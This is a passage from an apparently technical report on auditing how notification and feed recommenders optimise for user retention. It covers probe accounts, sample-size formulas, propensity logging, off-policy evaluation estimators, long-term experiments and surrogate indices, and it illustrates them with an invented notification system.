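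Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts they disagree with, and that X learns to show more such posts. Their data contain 961 engagement events from 149 people, of which 6.8 per cent, or about 65, would be replies. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, and they call for a causal test.

### Probes for a long horizon

These studies recorded what active accounts see. To find out how long a horizon a system optimises over, an auditor needs accounts whose future use is in doubt, such as those of users who stay away, ignore notifications or seem about to leave. A browser extension on a computer would not record notifications on a phone, so the auditor needs a real or emulated phone for each account that logs every notification.

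For the lapse probe, the auditor sets up accounts that use the app daily for four weeks, follow the same people and open the same share of notifications. The auditor then randomly assigns some accounts to stop using the app for 1, 7 or 28 days, while a control group continues daily use. During the absence, the phones stay on and nobody touches the notifications, because opening one would end the absence. The auditor records the number and type of notifications each day. A day without any is ambiguous, since the system may have held one back or had nothing to send. Having all the accounts follow the same people gives the system similar material to notify them about.

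The invented system has no users who drift away, so we add some here. Suppose that a notification raises an absent user's chance of visiting that day by 0.18 after one day away, 0.06 after 7 days and 0.02 after 28. A user who returns after one day would soon have come back anyway, so the return adds only one visit. A user who returns after 7 or 28 days also makes four later visits that would not otherwise have happened. Each notification also reduces later visits by 0.05 on average, because some people respond by switching notifications off. A notification sent after 7 days away therefore adds an average of 0.06 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.25 visits over the next 28 days.

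The second probe uses accounts that ignore notifications but open the app from its icon at the same times as the control accounts. A system trained on notification opens should send them far fewer notifications. A system trained on visits from any source should also send fewer if its data show that such users visit just as often after a hold. Neither response depends on the horizon, so the useful measurement is whether the system switches to quiet notifications. The table assumes the invented system treats these accounts as tired users, and it uses the earlier figures for both kinds of notification.

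The third probe compares accounts that appear to have different risks of leaving. In the last week, both kinds of account visit on the same three days and respond in the same way, but one has always visited three times a week, while the other has dropped from six visits a week. Suppose that a user who leaves would otherwise have made ten visits over the next 28 days. A notification that raises the risk of leaving by 1.5 percentage points then reduces expected visits by 0.15, and one that lowers the risk by the same amount increases them by 0.15.

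| Account | Next-day opens | Next-day opens, less 0.15 per send | Visits over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away for 1 day | +0.18: send | +0.03: send | +0.13: send |
| Away for 7 days | +0.06: send | −0.09: hold | +0.25: send |
| Away for 28 days | +0.02: send | −0.13: hold | +0.05: send |
| Ignores notifications, ordinary one available | +0.10: send | −0.05: hold | −0.014: hold |
| Ignores notifications, quiet one available | +0.10: send | −0.05: hold | +0.071: send |
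| Steady visitor, fresh | +0.20: send | +0.05: send | +0.086: send |
| Declining visitor, notifications drive such users away | +0.20: send | +0.05: send | −0.064: hold |
| Declining visitor, notifications keep such users | +0.20: send | +0.05: send | +0.236: send |

The recommender might instead be optimising surveyed satisfaction. If users who are absent or decline the survey would answer it as others do, that objective favours holding every ordinary notification. To find out whether it also favours holding quiet notifications, the operator would have to ask users about them.

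The lapse probe separates the two objectives that were hardest to tell apart earlier. A system rewarded for next-day opens and penalised for each send stops messaging a user who has been away for a week, while a system rewarded for visits over 28 days messages that user most at that point. Continued sending doesn't prove a long horizon, because a myopic system with a bonus for winning back absent users would also keep sending. A burst of messages on exactly the seventh day would suggest a scheduled campaign outside the trained policy.

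The probe with declining visitors is the weakest of the three. A system optimising long-run visits would treat these people differently only if notifications affect their risk of leaving, and an outsider rarely knows whether notifications raise or lower it. The system's estimate of how each account will respond today, which the outsider can't see, may also differ between the two accounts even though their last week of activity matches. Even a clear result would not settle whether the operator's claim is true. Sending more notifications to people who are drifting away would fit an objective of retention, but some of them may be leaving because that is in their long-term interest.

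### How many accounts

The number of accounts depends mainly on the size of the difference. To compare two sending rates p and q, with average r, an auditor needs about this many independent accounts in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and, in a two-sided test, a 5 per cent risk of reporting one that does not exist.

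| Sending rates to compare | Independent accounts per group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.72 | about 21 |
| 0.80 and 0.96 | about 64 |
| 0.30 and 0.45 | about 162 |
| 0.30 and 0.33 | about 3,760 |

The first two rows show how the far-sighted system's rates for tired and fresh users change once notifications stop tiring people and the operator retrains, while the myopic system's rates stay the same. An outsider who had kept some accounts running could detect this change with one tired-looking account for every three fresh-looking ones. At the other extreme, most outside auditors could not detect a difference of three percentage points. With one decision per account, the roughly 207 accounts in each of Morosini and colleagues' four conditions would be enough to distinguish a rate of 0.30 from one of about 0.43.

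All these figures assume independent accounts, and repeated observations of one account are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between two observations of the same account, then m observations carry as much information as

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kaplan and colleagues pooled 200 videos from each of two accounts and tested them as 400 separate observations. If ρ were only 0.01, those 400 would be worth about 134, and the gap between 30.5 and 16 per cent would still pass their 1 per cent threshold. If ρ were 0.05, they would be worth about 37, and it would not. Repeating the experiment with new accounts, as they did, is a better safeguard than scrolling further with the old ones.

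Suppose each account supplies 28 daily notification decisions, with a correlation of 0.1 between them. These count as 7.6 independent decisions, so distinguishing a rate of 0.30 from 0.33 takes about 500 accounts per group. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 1,950. Accounts that share a persona can also resemble one another. Morosini and colleagues allowed for this when they compared the feeds by resampling whole personas, so their precision is limited by the 14 personas rather than the 826 accounts.

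### When the accounts or the system mislead

Test accounts can behave in ways that almost no person would. Morosini and colleagues' accounts acted on about 63 per cent of posts, partly because their instructions asked them to act on at least one in every five posts, but they followed only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. Personas generated by a language model may also be caricatures. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used such personas to test targeted advertising, and expert reviewers found them mostly credible but noted some stereotyping and invented details. Comparing two accounts with the same flaw removes part of the problem, but it does not show how the system treats real people, whose histories may lead it to respond differently.

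On the first day of Morosini and colleagues' study, when the accounts were new, the For You feed had 21.7 per cent fewer left-leaning posts than the Following feed. Over the first week the gap was 6.2 per cent, and it then stayed about the same. A lapse probe that began on the second day would mix the effect of absence with the effect of the system's initial recommendations to an account it had little data on.

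The system may also change during the test. Four weeks of use followed by a 28-day absence takes 56 days, and operators can retrain or retune their systems several times in that period. If the auditor starts the absences on different dates so that they all end on the same day, every group is exposed to the same version when the groups are compared. But groups with the same number of active days and absences of different lengths will then differ in account age, so the auditor also needs control accounts of each age that never lapse.

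Finally, the operator's software may detect the test. Morosini and colleagues lost 294 of their planned accounts to verification failures, and X temporarily locked some of the others. The simulations in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) involved a related trade-off, because a test account that steers more directly towards its goal looks less like a person and is more likely to trigger a filter. Even if the operator doesn't intend to deceive anyone, a spam filter that sends fewer notifications to suspicious accounts would be enough to make it look as if the system stops notifying absent users. An operator that wanted to pass the audit could also deliberately treat recognised accounts more gently.

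An auditor can check for this by asking volunteers for their notification records and selecting those who happened to stay away for a week. These volunteers differ from test accounts in many ways, so small differences in notifications are weak evidence. But if the volunteers' notifications continue through the seventh day while those of the test accounts stop on the second, the auditor should not use the test accounts to judge the operator's claim.

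## Logging what the system could have done instead

An auditor can see from test accounts and volunteers' records which notifications the system sent, but not which ones it held back, how likely a different choice was, or what the same people would have done after that choice. An operator can record the options and their probabilities when the system makes each decision, but can rarely reconstruct them a year later.

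### What each record should contain

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| User state | The values the system used, as they stood at the moment of the decision | The auditor compares users whom the system had reason to treat differently |
| Eligible options | Everything the system could have chosen, and the rule that excluded the rest | A daily limit looks like a preference of the model |
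| Chosen action | The policy's choice, and what reached the user if a later filter changed it | The auditor credits the policy with the filter's decisions |
| Propensity | The probability of the final action, after all filters and random overrides | Estimates for other policies come out too high or too low |
| Model version | The trained model and the adjustable settings in force, such as Douyin's penalty weight | The auditor averages over two different objectives |
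| Random seed | The number from which the software generated its random draw | Nobody can re-run the decision |
| Later outcomes | Visits, disabled notifications and deleted apps over the whole horizon, for everyone | People who leave drop out of the count |
| Decisions to send nothing | A full record for every hold | The sends have nothing to stand against |

The propensity is the easiest field to get wrong. To collect its week of data, LinkedIn ignored its usual rule with a small probability ε and chose between sending and holding with equal probability. If ε is 0.1 and the rule favours holding, the propensity of a send is 0.05, because only half of the random choices are sends. Recording 0.1 instead would halve every estimate that relied on those sends. Yuan and colleagues list two requirements for evaluating policies from a log, which are that the probabilities are recorded correctly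 and that every action has some chance of being chosen in every state.

An auditor can check the propensities in two ways. First, running the logged model version on the logged state with the logged seed should reproduce the action. Second, among 1,000 independent decisions with a recorded sending propensity of 0.3, the number of sends should fall between about 272 and 328 in 95 per cent of such samples.

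The log should also record whether each action came from the policy's own ranking of the options or from a random override, since overrides do not reflect how strongly the system favours an action.

### Two practices with one name

Engineers use "counterfactual logging" for two practices. The first is recording the propensities of the available options, as described above. The second, explained in Spotify's page on experiments, *counterfactual logging*, is recording what another version of the system would have shown in the same situation, alongside what the user saw. "Shadow log" is a clearer name for this second kind of record.

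A shadow log shows where two versions disagree, but not how users would have reacted to the version they didn't see. It can still make an experiment more precise. If the versions choose differently in only 5 per cent of decisions, comparing outcomes for those decisions alone cuts the variance of the estimated overall effect by a factor of about 20.

A shadow log can also help audit the objective. The operator could retrain the invented system at γ = 0 on the same reward and record what this version would do, without letting it send anything to users. The auditor would then have the second policy needed to recover the reward. The comparison works one decision at a time, because the live version still determines how often users become tired.

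### Estimating a policy that nobody ran

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data collected under another. Write π₀ for the policy that produced the log and π₁ for the one the auditor wants to evaluate. For decision i, the log holds the user's state xᵢ, the action aᵢ and an outcome rᵢ, such as 1 for a visit and 0 for none. The inverse-propensity estimate of the average outcome under π₁ is

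(1/n) × Σ [π₁(aᵢ|xᵢ) ÷ π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Weighting each logged outcome by π₁(a|x)/π₀(a|x) corrects for the log containing too few of the actions that the logging policy π₀ rarely takes. In state x, action a enters the log with probability π₀(a|x). Multiplying this by the weight gives π₁(a|x), the probability that the new policy would take the action. Averaged over actions and states, the weighted outcomes therefore equal the new policy's average outcome.

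The cancellation fails if π₀(a|x) is zero for an action that the new policy would take, because the logs then contain no examples of that action in that context. It also fails if the recorded propensity is wrong. The auditor must also assume that sending a notification to one user does not change how others behave, which is doubtful when the notification invites the user to reply to a friend.

### A thousand days of tired users

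Suppose the invented operator's log has 1,000 decisions about tired users, each about a different person. These people visit more often than the tired users in earlier sections, and some leave for good. "Active after 28 days" means the person opened the app at least once in the week beginning 28 days after the decision.

| Action | Decisions | Opened the app within 24 hours | Active after 28 days |
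|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 300 | 120 (40%) | 225 (75%) |
| Hold | 700 | 210 (30%) | 560 (80%) |

To estimate next-day opens if the system had sent to all 1,000 users, the auditor divides the 120 opens after sends by the propensity of 0.3 and gets 400, or 40 per cent. For holding from all 1,000, the auditor divides the 210 opens after holds by 0.7 and gets 300, or 30 per cent. The same calculation for later activity gives 75 per cent for sending and 80 per cent for holding. Because every user has the same propensity here, comparing the two rows of the table gives the same results. Weighting by propensity becomes necessary when propensities differ between users.

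A send therefore raises next-day opens by 10 percentage points and lowers later activity by 5. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first effect is about 3.5 to 16.5 points. The interval for the second is from a fall of 10.7 points to a rise of 0.7, so 1,000 days are not quite enough to show that sends reduce later activity. The auditor would need about 2,700 days for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 5 points. From here on, we assume that a larger log has confirmed both effects.

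The system held in 70 per cent of these cases. If it usually takes the action that its objective favours, this is evidence that the objective is not next-day opens, because that objective would favour sending. If the objective instead combines next-day opens with 28-day activity and nothing else, the holds suggest that it values a user who is still active after 28 days at two or more next-day opens.

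Several other objectives could also explain the decision not to send. With the earlier penalty of 0.15 per send, a system that ignores everything after today would make the same decision, and so would one that maximises surveyed satisfaction. One operator may hold back because tired people dislike interruptions, and another because interrupted people visit less a month later. Their logs would be identical, because a log records the consequences of an action but not the reason for taking it.

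To tell whether a system is optimising for users' satisfaction or for later visits, the auditor has to find users for whom the two conflict. Suppose some tired users have an unread message from a colleague, and for them a send raises later activity from 80 to 84 per cent but lowers the share who are content. A system that usually sends to these users is favouring later visits over satisfaction. Detecting the 4-point rise would take about 3,300 decisions within the group. An auditor who searches many groups will also find some differences due to chance, so it is safer to search one half of the log and confirm any finding in the other.

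*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between early and late outcomes in the log of a push-notification system. A large consumer marketplace had sent five versions of a message with roughly equal probability and rewarded its system for a same-day signal. Users who produced this signal were more likely to make a purchase, booking or similar conversion within 30 days. But across the five messages, the rank correlation between the signal and conversions was about −0.8, so the reward tended to favour the messages that converted worse. Lee and colleagues treat this only as a warning sign, because five messages leave a wide margin of error. In a later test, a one-day reward again favoured messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, but the messages in that test hardly differed in their effect on conversions.

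### Adding a model of outcomes

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts the outcome of each action. It starts from the model's prediction for the new policy and adds the weighted average of the model's errors:

(1/n) × Σ { prediction for π₁ + [π₁(aᵢ|xᵢ) ÷ π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × (rᵢ − prediction for aᵢ) }

Suppose a model predicts that 70 per cent of tired users will be active 28 days after a send. For the 300 sends in the log, it predicts 210 active users, 15 fewer than the true number. Dividing 15 by 0.3 and then by 1,000 gives a correction of 0.05, which raises the estimate to the correct 75 per cent.

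The method also protects against wrong propensities if the model is correct. An auditor who believed that the system sends with probability 0.25 would, from the weights alone, estimate 90 per cent for sending and 75 per cent for holding, so sends would seem to increase later activity. A correct model's errors average zero, and they still average zero when multiplied by the wrong weight. If the model and the propensities are both wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

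### From one decision to thirty

The figures of 75 and 80 per cent describe the effect of one decision, after which the system carries on as usual for 28 days. They do not show what would happen if it sent to tired users every day for a month. Estimating that requires a weight for the whole schedule, which is the product of the weights for each day.

Suppose the system tosses a fair coin every day to decide whether to send or hold, and the auditor wants to evaluate one 30-day schedule of sends and holds. The chance that a user receives exactly this schedule is one in 2³⁰, or about one in 1.07 billion. In a log of a few hundred million users, probably nobody received it, in which case the estimate is zero. If one user did, that user's outcome is multiplied by 1.07 billion. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance roughly doubles with every extra day. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*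 (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon".

The problem is smaller when the logging policy resembles the policy under evaluation. The invented system usually sends to fresh users and holds for tired ones, so about one fresh user in 4,200 gets treatment that follows that rule exactly for 30 days, and about one in 80 billion gets it for 90 days.

### Weights for each step

The simplest remedy is to weight each day's outcome only by the decisions up to that day, since later decisions cannot have affected it. If a coin toss settles each day's decision, about 977 of a million users will match the schedule for the first ten days, which is enough for a rough estimate of visits on day ten. After 20 days, the expected number of matching users is below one.

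Per-step weights do not always reduce the variance over a finite horizon, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*. For example, if everyone earns 1 on the first day and −1 on the second, each person's total is zero, and weighting the total gives zero for everybody. Weighting the days separately gives +2 for people who matched only the first decision and −2 for those who matched both. The average is still zero, but only because the positive and negative errors cancel.

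Analysts often cap the largest weights to make the estimate less variable, but this biases it. In the coin-toss example, capping the day-ten weight of 1,024 at 100 would shrink the estimate for that day to about a tenth of its true value. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which evaluates a recommender trained on rewards over a whole session, attributes a discrepancy in its step-wise estimate to capped weights and an imperfect estimate of the logging policy.

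At LinkedIn, Prabhakar and colleagues weighted each outcome only by the decision immediately before it, because they considered the products of weights across successive decisions too variable for their data. Compared with live tests of six policies, these one-step estimates were consistently too high but rose and fell with the live results. The squared correlation was 0.94 for the number of notifications and 0.90 for sessions, but only 0.68 for weekly users, the measure closest to a long-run outcome.

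The one-step shortcut is seriously flawed for auditing long-run effects because it leaves out a policy's effect on tomorrow's users. The table applies the shortcut to an unlimited log from the invented system, using the visit probabilities from the earlier sections.

| Policy | One-step estimate of visits per day | True visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| Send to everyone | 0.370 | 0.320 |
| Send to fresh users, hold for tired ones | 0.327 | 0.329 |
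| Hold for everyone | 0.213 | 0.260 |

The shortcut ranks the policy of sending to everyone highest, but that policy would leave users tired on 60 per cent of days, compared with 43 per cent in the log.

### Weights for states

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids the product by weighting states. The auditor estimates how often users would be in a given state under the new policy, divides that by how often they are in that state in the log, and corrects for the single action taken there.

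In the invented system's log, users are tired on 20 per cent of days that follow a hold, so they would be tired on 20 per cent of days under a policy that never sends. Fresh days make up 56.7 per cent of the log and tired days 43.3 per cent. To match the never-send policy, each fresh day should therefore count 0.80 ÷ 0.567 = 1.41 times, and each tired day 0.20 ÷ 0.433 = 0.46 times. Dividing these weights by the probability of a hold gives a largest weight of about 7, whether the horizon is a month or a year. The estimate is 0.26 visits per day, which is the true value.

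Real systems have far more than two states, so they need to be simplified. Yuan and colleagues dropped features that notifications cannot affect and divided each remaining feature into ten bins. In their simulations, weighting whole sequences of actions had the least bias and the most variance, one-step weighting had the most bias and the least variance, and state weighting was in between on both. Finer bins would reduce the bias and increase the variance.

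All of this assumes that the recorded state captures every way that past notifications affect later behaviour. A person who has decided to delete the app after one more interruption looks the same in the log as someone who has not. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* that generic methods allowing for such hidden states bring back the exponential growth in variance.

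They describe a system at Uber that estimates how delayed food deliveries affect a customer's later orders. To avoid the problem, they estimate only the effect of making delays slightly more or less common. The auditor then doesn't need to multiply weights across days. Each decision gets a weight for that day alone, applied to the sum of outcomes over the following K days, as in the 1,000-day example. This requires that the effects fade with time and that K be large enough to cover most of them.

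In the invented system, one more send to a tired user gains 0.10 visits today and loses 0.11 later, so sending slightly more to tired users would slightly reduce visits. This estimate is less reliable for large changes. Scaling it up to predict the effect of always sending to tired users gives a loss of 0.0030 visits per day, while the true loss is 0.0040. For many audits, estimating the effect of a small change is enough. If sending slightly less would clearly increase long-run visits, an operator who claims to maximise them would need to explain why the system doesn't send less.

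### Learned models and later rewards

An auditor can also use the log to build a model of users and test any schedule on simulated people. In the invented system, this requires only estimates of how often users visit and become tired after each action. The variance then does not grow sharply with the horizon, but if the model omits some feature of real behaviour, such as people leaving after a third notification in a week, it will be wrong at every horizon.

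Such errors are hard to spot because the results look precise. Lee and colleagues tested outcome models on about 10,000 logged recommendations from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN. The true click rate of the policy under evaluation was 0.420 per cent, which fell outside the model's 95 per cent interval of 0.438 to 0.474 per cent. The intervals for estimates based on weights contained the true rate but were about 20 times as wide. In their simulated data, the model's error did not shrink as the log grew.

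*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, the noise in late outcomes, by using early outcomes to make better use of the log. In the 1,000-day example, 33 per cent of users opened the app within a day, and 40 per cent would have done so if the system had sent to everyone. The method gives users who opened the app a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.33 = 1.21 and the others a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.67 = 0.90. All 1,000 decisions then contribute to the estimate, whereas ordinary weights discard the 700 holds and count each send 3.33 times.

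These weights would be sufficient if an action affected later activity only through early opens. But suppose that 90 per cent of people who open are active after 28 days whatever the system did, while among people who do not open, 65 per cent are active after a send and about 76 per cent after a hold. The new weights alone would then give estimates of later activity of 79.7 per cent for sending and 78.0 per cent for holding, which reverses the true order. Saito and colleagues therefore add a model for the part of the effect that early outcomes do not capture. The model can be wrong about the level of later activity as long as it gets the difference between actions right, which here is about 11 points among people who did not open.

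A three-week experiment on a music streaming service tested the method with about four million users and three recommendation policies. Doubly robust estimation had a mean squared error 9 to 15 per cent larger than the new method's. This gain is useful, but the "long-term" outcome was streams on day 21, and the formula weights a single decision rather than a sequence. The method makes a late outcome easier to estimate, but a 30-day schedule is still difficult to evaluate.

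### Fixed rules and whole feeds

Many deployed systems make no random choices. If a rule always withholds notifications from tired users, their propensity of receiving one is zero, and the log contains no evidence about what sending one would do. If the rule is a threshold, as at Twitter, the auditor can compare notifications that just missed it with those that just passed, but the result applies only to borderline cases.

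A feed that fills six places from 100 videos has about 858 billion possible orderings, so even a random ranker will almost never produce the one that the auditor wants to evaluate. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual assumptions for simplifying the problem. If people react to each item regardless of what surrounds it, the auditor needs only the probability of that item appearing in that position. If they read from the top down, the auditor needs the probability of the whole sequence up to that position. Neither assumption helps much with retention, because a return visit the next day is a response to the whole feed.

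When the ranker is fully deterministic, all of these estimators fail in a predictable direction because they assign a value of zero to rankings that never occurred. If the new policy would produce the logged ranking 10 per cent of the time, the estimate includes only the value from that 10 per cent.

Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in users' clicks in place of the randomness the system lacks. Even if the order never changes, people click on the third item only some of the time. The estimator weights what follows a click by the ratio of the item's click probability under the new policy to its click probability in the log. An item with a click probability of 0.2 in the log and 0.48 under the new policy gets a weight of 2.4. This works if every item people would click under the new policy has some chance of a click under the old one, and if what a person does after clicking doesn't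 depend on the other items on the screen.

In simulations with 1,000 logged rankings of six items, the new estimator had smaller errors than the older ones. It also did better in a test with viewing data from Kuaishou and invented click probabilities, although some bias remained when both the old and new policies were deterministic. An auditor could use it to estimate purchases or viewing time after a click, but not to evaluate a decision to send nothing, because the user then has nothing to click.

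A feed's operator can make the audit easier by randomising the weights that produce the ranking instead of the ranking itself. If Kuaishou added small random changes to RLUR's eight ranking weights and recorded them, the auditor could estimate how each weight affects later visits without considering the billions of possible orderings.

### When the log has gaps

If a log lacks propensities, an auditor may try to estimate them from the recorded states and actions, but this can produce large errors. In Qiu and colleagues' simulated delivery market, faster dispatch reduced late deliveries by about 4 percentage points and raised the value of customers by 5.8 per cent in a long simulated experiment. The raw comparison between late and punctual orders gave an estimate of 61 per cent. Using propensities from a neural network trained to predict delays as accurately as possible gave 17 per cent, while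 using propensities chosen to match late and punctual orders on their recorded characteristics gave 5.3 per cent. The simulation guaranteed that delays were random among orders with the same recorded characteristics, an assumption that an auditor of a real system would have to justify.

Missing outcomes can reverse a finding. In the 1,000-day example, 75 people were inactive 28 days after a send and 140 after a hold. Suppose 40 of the 75 and 30 of the 140 had deleted the app, and the operator's software removed their records. The log would then show 225 of 260 users active after a send (87 per cent) and 560 of 670 after a hold (84 per cent). Sends would seem to keep more people on the app than holds because the records of people who had deleted it were missing.

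If the operator never recorded holds, as at Twitter, the auditor cannot calculate the missing comparison and has to ask for new data. With a sending probability of 0.3, detecting a 5-point fall in later activity would take 2,700 tired days and include about 800 sends. With a probability of 0.05, it would take about 12,300 tired days but only about 615 sends, so the operator would disturb fewer tired people by using a lower sending probability for longer.

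## Long experiments and early stand-ins for late outcomes

A decision log can show how one extra notification affects a user, but it rarely shows how a different system would affect the same people over six months. An operator can measure that directly by running each system on a separate, randomly chosen group of users for that long. A holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays on an older or simpler system while everyone else gets the current one.

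An ordinary A/B test has the same structure but stops much sooner. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments at these platforms typically last between three days and three months, although at least seven platforms have tested some single features for longer. Participants agreed that platforms care most about outcomes over a quarter or a year and usually estimate them by extrapolating from short tests.

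A holdout can also cover many changes at once. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how large platforms withhold all the changes under test from some users to measure their cumulative effect. Facebook's holdout made it possible to study the effects of advertising over nine years, although it was not set up for that purpose. But a difference between the holdout and everyone else reflects hundreds of changes and can't be attributed to any one of them. Even a single feature can change during its test, because engineers keep improving it and the model keeps learning from new data.

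### What changes after the first month

Sigerson and colleagues report that, on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, the share visible after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/30)

This gives 15 per cent after one week, 28 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three months. Real curves can be less regular. Kuaishou's gains from RLUR, for example, rose sharply between days 80 and 100.

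In some experiments, the effect changed direction. Facebook ran an experiment for more than a year in which it filtered notifications so that users got only relevant ones. According to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite an account by Meta's analysts, time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. They do not report how large either change was or when time spent rose above the control group's. A team that judged the filter by time spent in the first weeks would have rejected it.

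Meta (2022) describes a related change on Instagram. The system began targeting the users and notifications for which sending was expected to make the most difference, rather than choosing notifications by the predicted chance of a click. It sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline.

Sigerson and colleagues collect several other cases in which the early result was a poor guide:

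| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a test group | About 0.4% more impressions after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and "tabloid-style" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
| Pinterest added badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

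Most workshop participants considered such reversals rare and thought that the published literature overstates them because they are interesting. Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The evidence is selective, though, because teams usually stop experiments with very bad early results and never learn whether those would have recovered. Participants also said that reversals are more common in some areas, including changes to content quality. Short tests are therefore less reliable for auditing whether a feed sacrifices quality for immediate engagement.

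Short tests can also miss the users whose retention is most uncertain. If a test enrols users when they open the app, someone who opens it on one day in thirty has only about a 21 per cent chance of entering a one-week test. The average across enrolled users can then hide harm to occasional users, as it did in Pinterest's failed launch.

### How Google separated a change in users from a change in treatment

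A long A/B test still leaves a puzzle about the cause of the difference. Treated users may behave differently because of what they are seeing today, or because months of treatment have changed them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, faced this problem with Google's search advertisements. They wanted to know whether people learn to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones, or to click more after seeing good ones. The immediate effect of a treatment shifts with the season and with other updates, and even a small shift can swamp the slower change in users. They found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment:

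1. In a pre-period, both groups receive the same treatment, which checks that the random assignment worked.
2. During the treatment period, usually about three months, one group gets treatment A and the other gets B.
3. In a post-period, both groups again receive the same treatment. Any difference between them now comes from their earlier treatment.

The result arrives only at the end, so the team added another group that also gets B but contains different people each day, drawn from a large pool that otherwise gets A. On any given day, both groups get the same treatment, but the new group has a history of A and the long-term group has a history of B. Google calls this the cookie-day method because it identifies browsers by cookies, the small files that websites store on them.

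To see what the design adds, let A be the invented notification system's current policy and B a policy of sending notifications to everyone every day.

| Treatment today | Earlier treatment | Users who are tired today | Visits per user today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Current policy | 43% | 0.317 |
| Send to everyone | Current policy | 43% | 0.370 |
| Send to everyone | Send to everyone | 60% | 0.320 |
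| Current policy | Send to everyone | 60% | 0.262 |

A one-day A/B test compares the first two rows and measures a gain of 0.053 visits. A long A/B test compares the first and third rows and measures a gain of only 0.003, which could easily be mistaken for no effect. The second and third rows show that the gain is smaller in the long test because, on a day when everyone gets a notification, people with a history of daily notifications make 0.050 fewer visits than people without that history.

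The post-period comparison, between the first and last rows, gives a loss of 0.055. The figures differ because the two groups get the same policy but not the same notifications. The current policy sends to 58 per cent of the control group but only 50 per cent of the other group, which has more tired users. If the operator held every notification on that day, the loss would be 0.033. An auditor using this design on a personalised system should therefore make sure that both groups receive the same things in the post-period, not only that the same software chooses them. The measurement also has to start immediately, because users in this system recover within days.

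Hohnhold and colleagues applied the cookie-day method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, and the same learning rate fitted all ten. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the changes in willingness to click to the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they linked to. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited.

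Each study took about three months, so the team had few data points for building a model to predict long-run effects. They also found the effects of interface changes much harder to predict than those of changes to the advertisements.

### The surrogate index

Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and cannot wait months for each, so they use proxies for late outcomes. The simplest is an "autosurrogate", the short-run effect on the metric of interest, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome.

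The method needs two sets of data. In the historical data, the analyst sees early measures S, background characteristics X and the late outcome Y. In the new experiment, the analyst sees S, X and who received the treatment, but Y has not happened yet. The surrogate index is the average late outcome of past users with the same early measures and background:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

In a randomised experiment, the estimated long-run effect is then

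average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

If the relationship is linear, this amounts to multiplying the effect on each early measure by its historical coefficient and adding the results.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, assignment to the treatment must be as good as random, which an A/B test ensures. Second, among people with the same S and X, knowing who got the treatment must not help to predict Y. This assumption, called surrogacy, means that the treatment affects Y only through the early measures. The third assumption, comparability, is that the relationship between S and Y is the same in the historical data and the experiment.

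Surrogacy fails when a notification raises visits now and annoyance later. In an invented test, extra notifications add 0.1 days of visits per user in the first week. Historically, each extra day of visits in that week goes with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of being active six months later, so an index based on visits predicts a gain of 0.4 points. But the notifications also annoy people, and some switch them off. Past users who switched them off were 30 points less likely to be active after six months. For simplicity, the historical coefficients in this example stay the same whichever measures the analyst includes, and annoyance affects later activity only through switching notifications off.

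| Early measures in the index | Calculation, in percentage points | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in week 1 | 0.1 × 4 | +0.40 |
| Visits and switch-offs in week 1, when switch-offs are up 0.5 points | 0.40 − 0.005 × 30 | +0.25 |
| Visits in week 1 and switch-offs over four weeks, when switch-offs are up 3 points | 0.40 − 0.03 × 30 | −0.50 |

The true effect is −0.50. Adding the right measure helps little in the first week, because most of the annoyed users have not yet used the settings.

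Athey and colleagues show how to bound such an error. If the part of the effect that bypasses the early measures is at most c in either direction, the true effect lies within c × k of the estimate, where k is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the experiment. When the early measures barely differ between the groups, as here, k is close to 1. An auditor who allowed for a bypass of up to half a point would therefore get a range from −0.1 to +0.9 around the first estimate, and could not tell whether the notifications help. The bypass in this example is actually 0.9 points, so the true effect is outside even that range.

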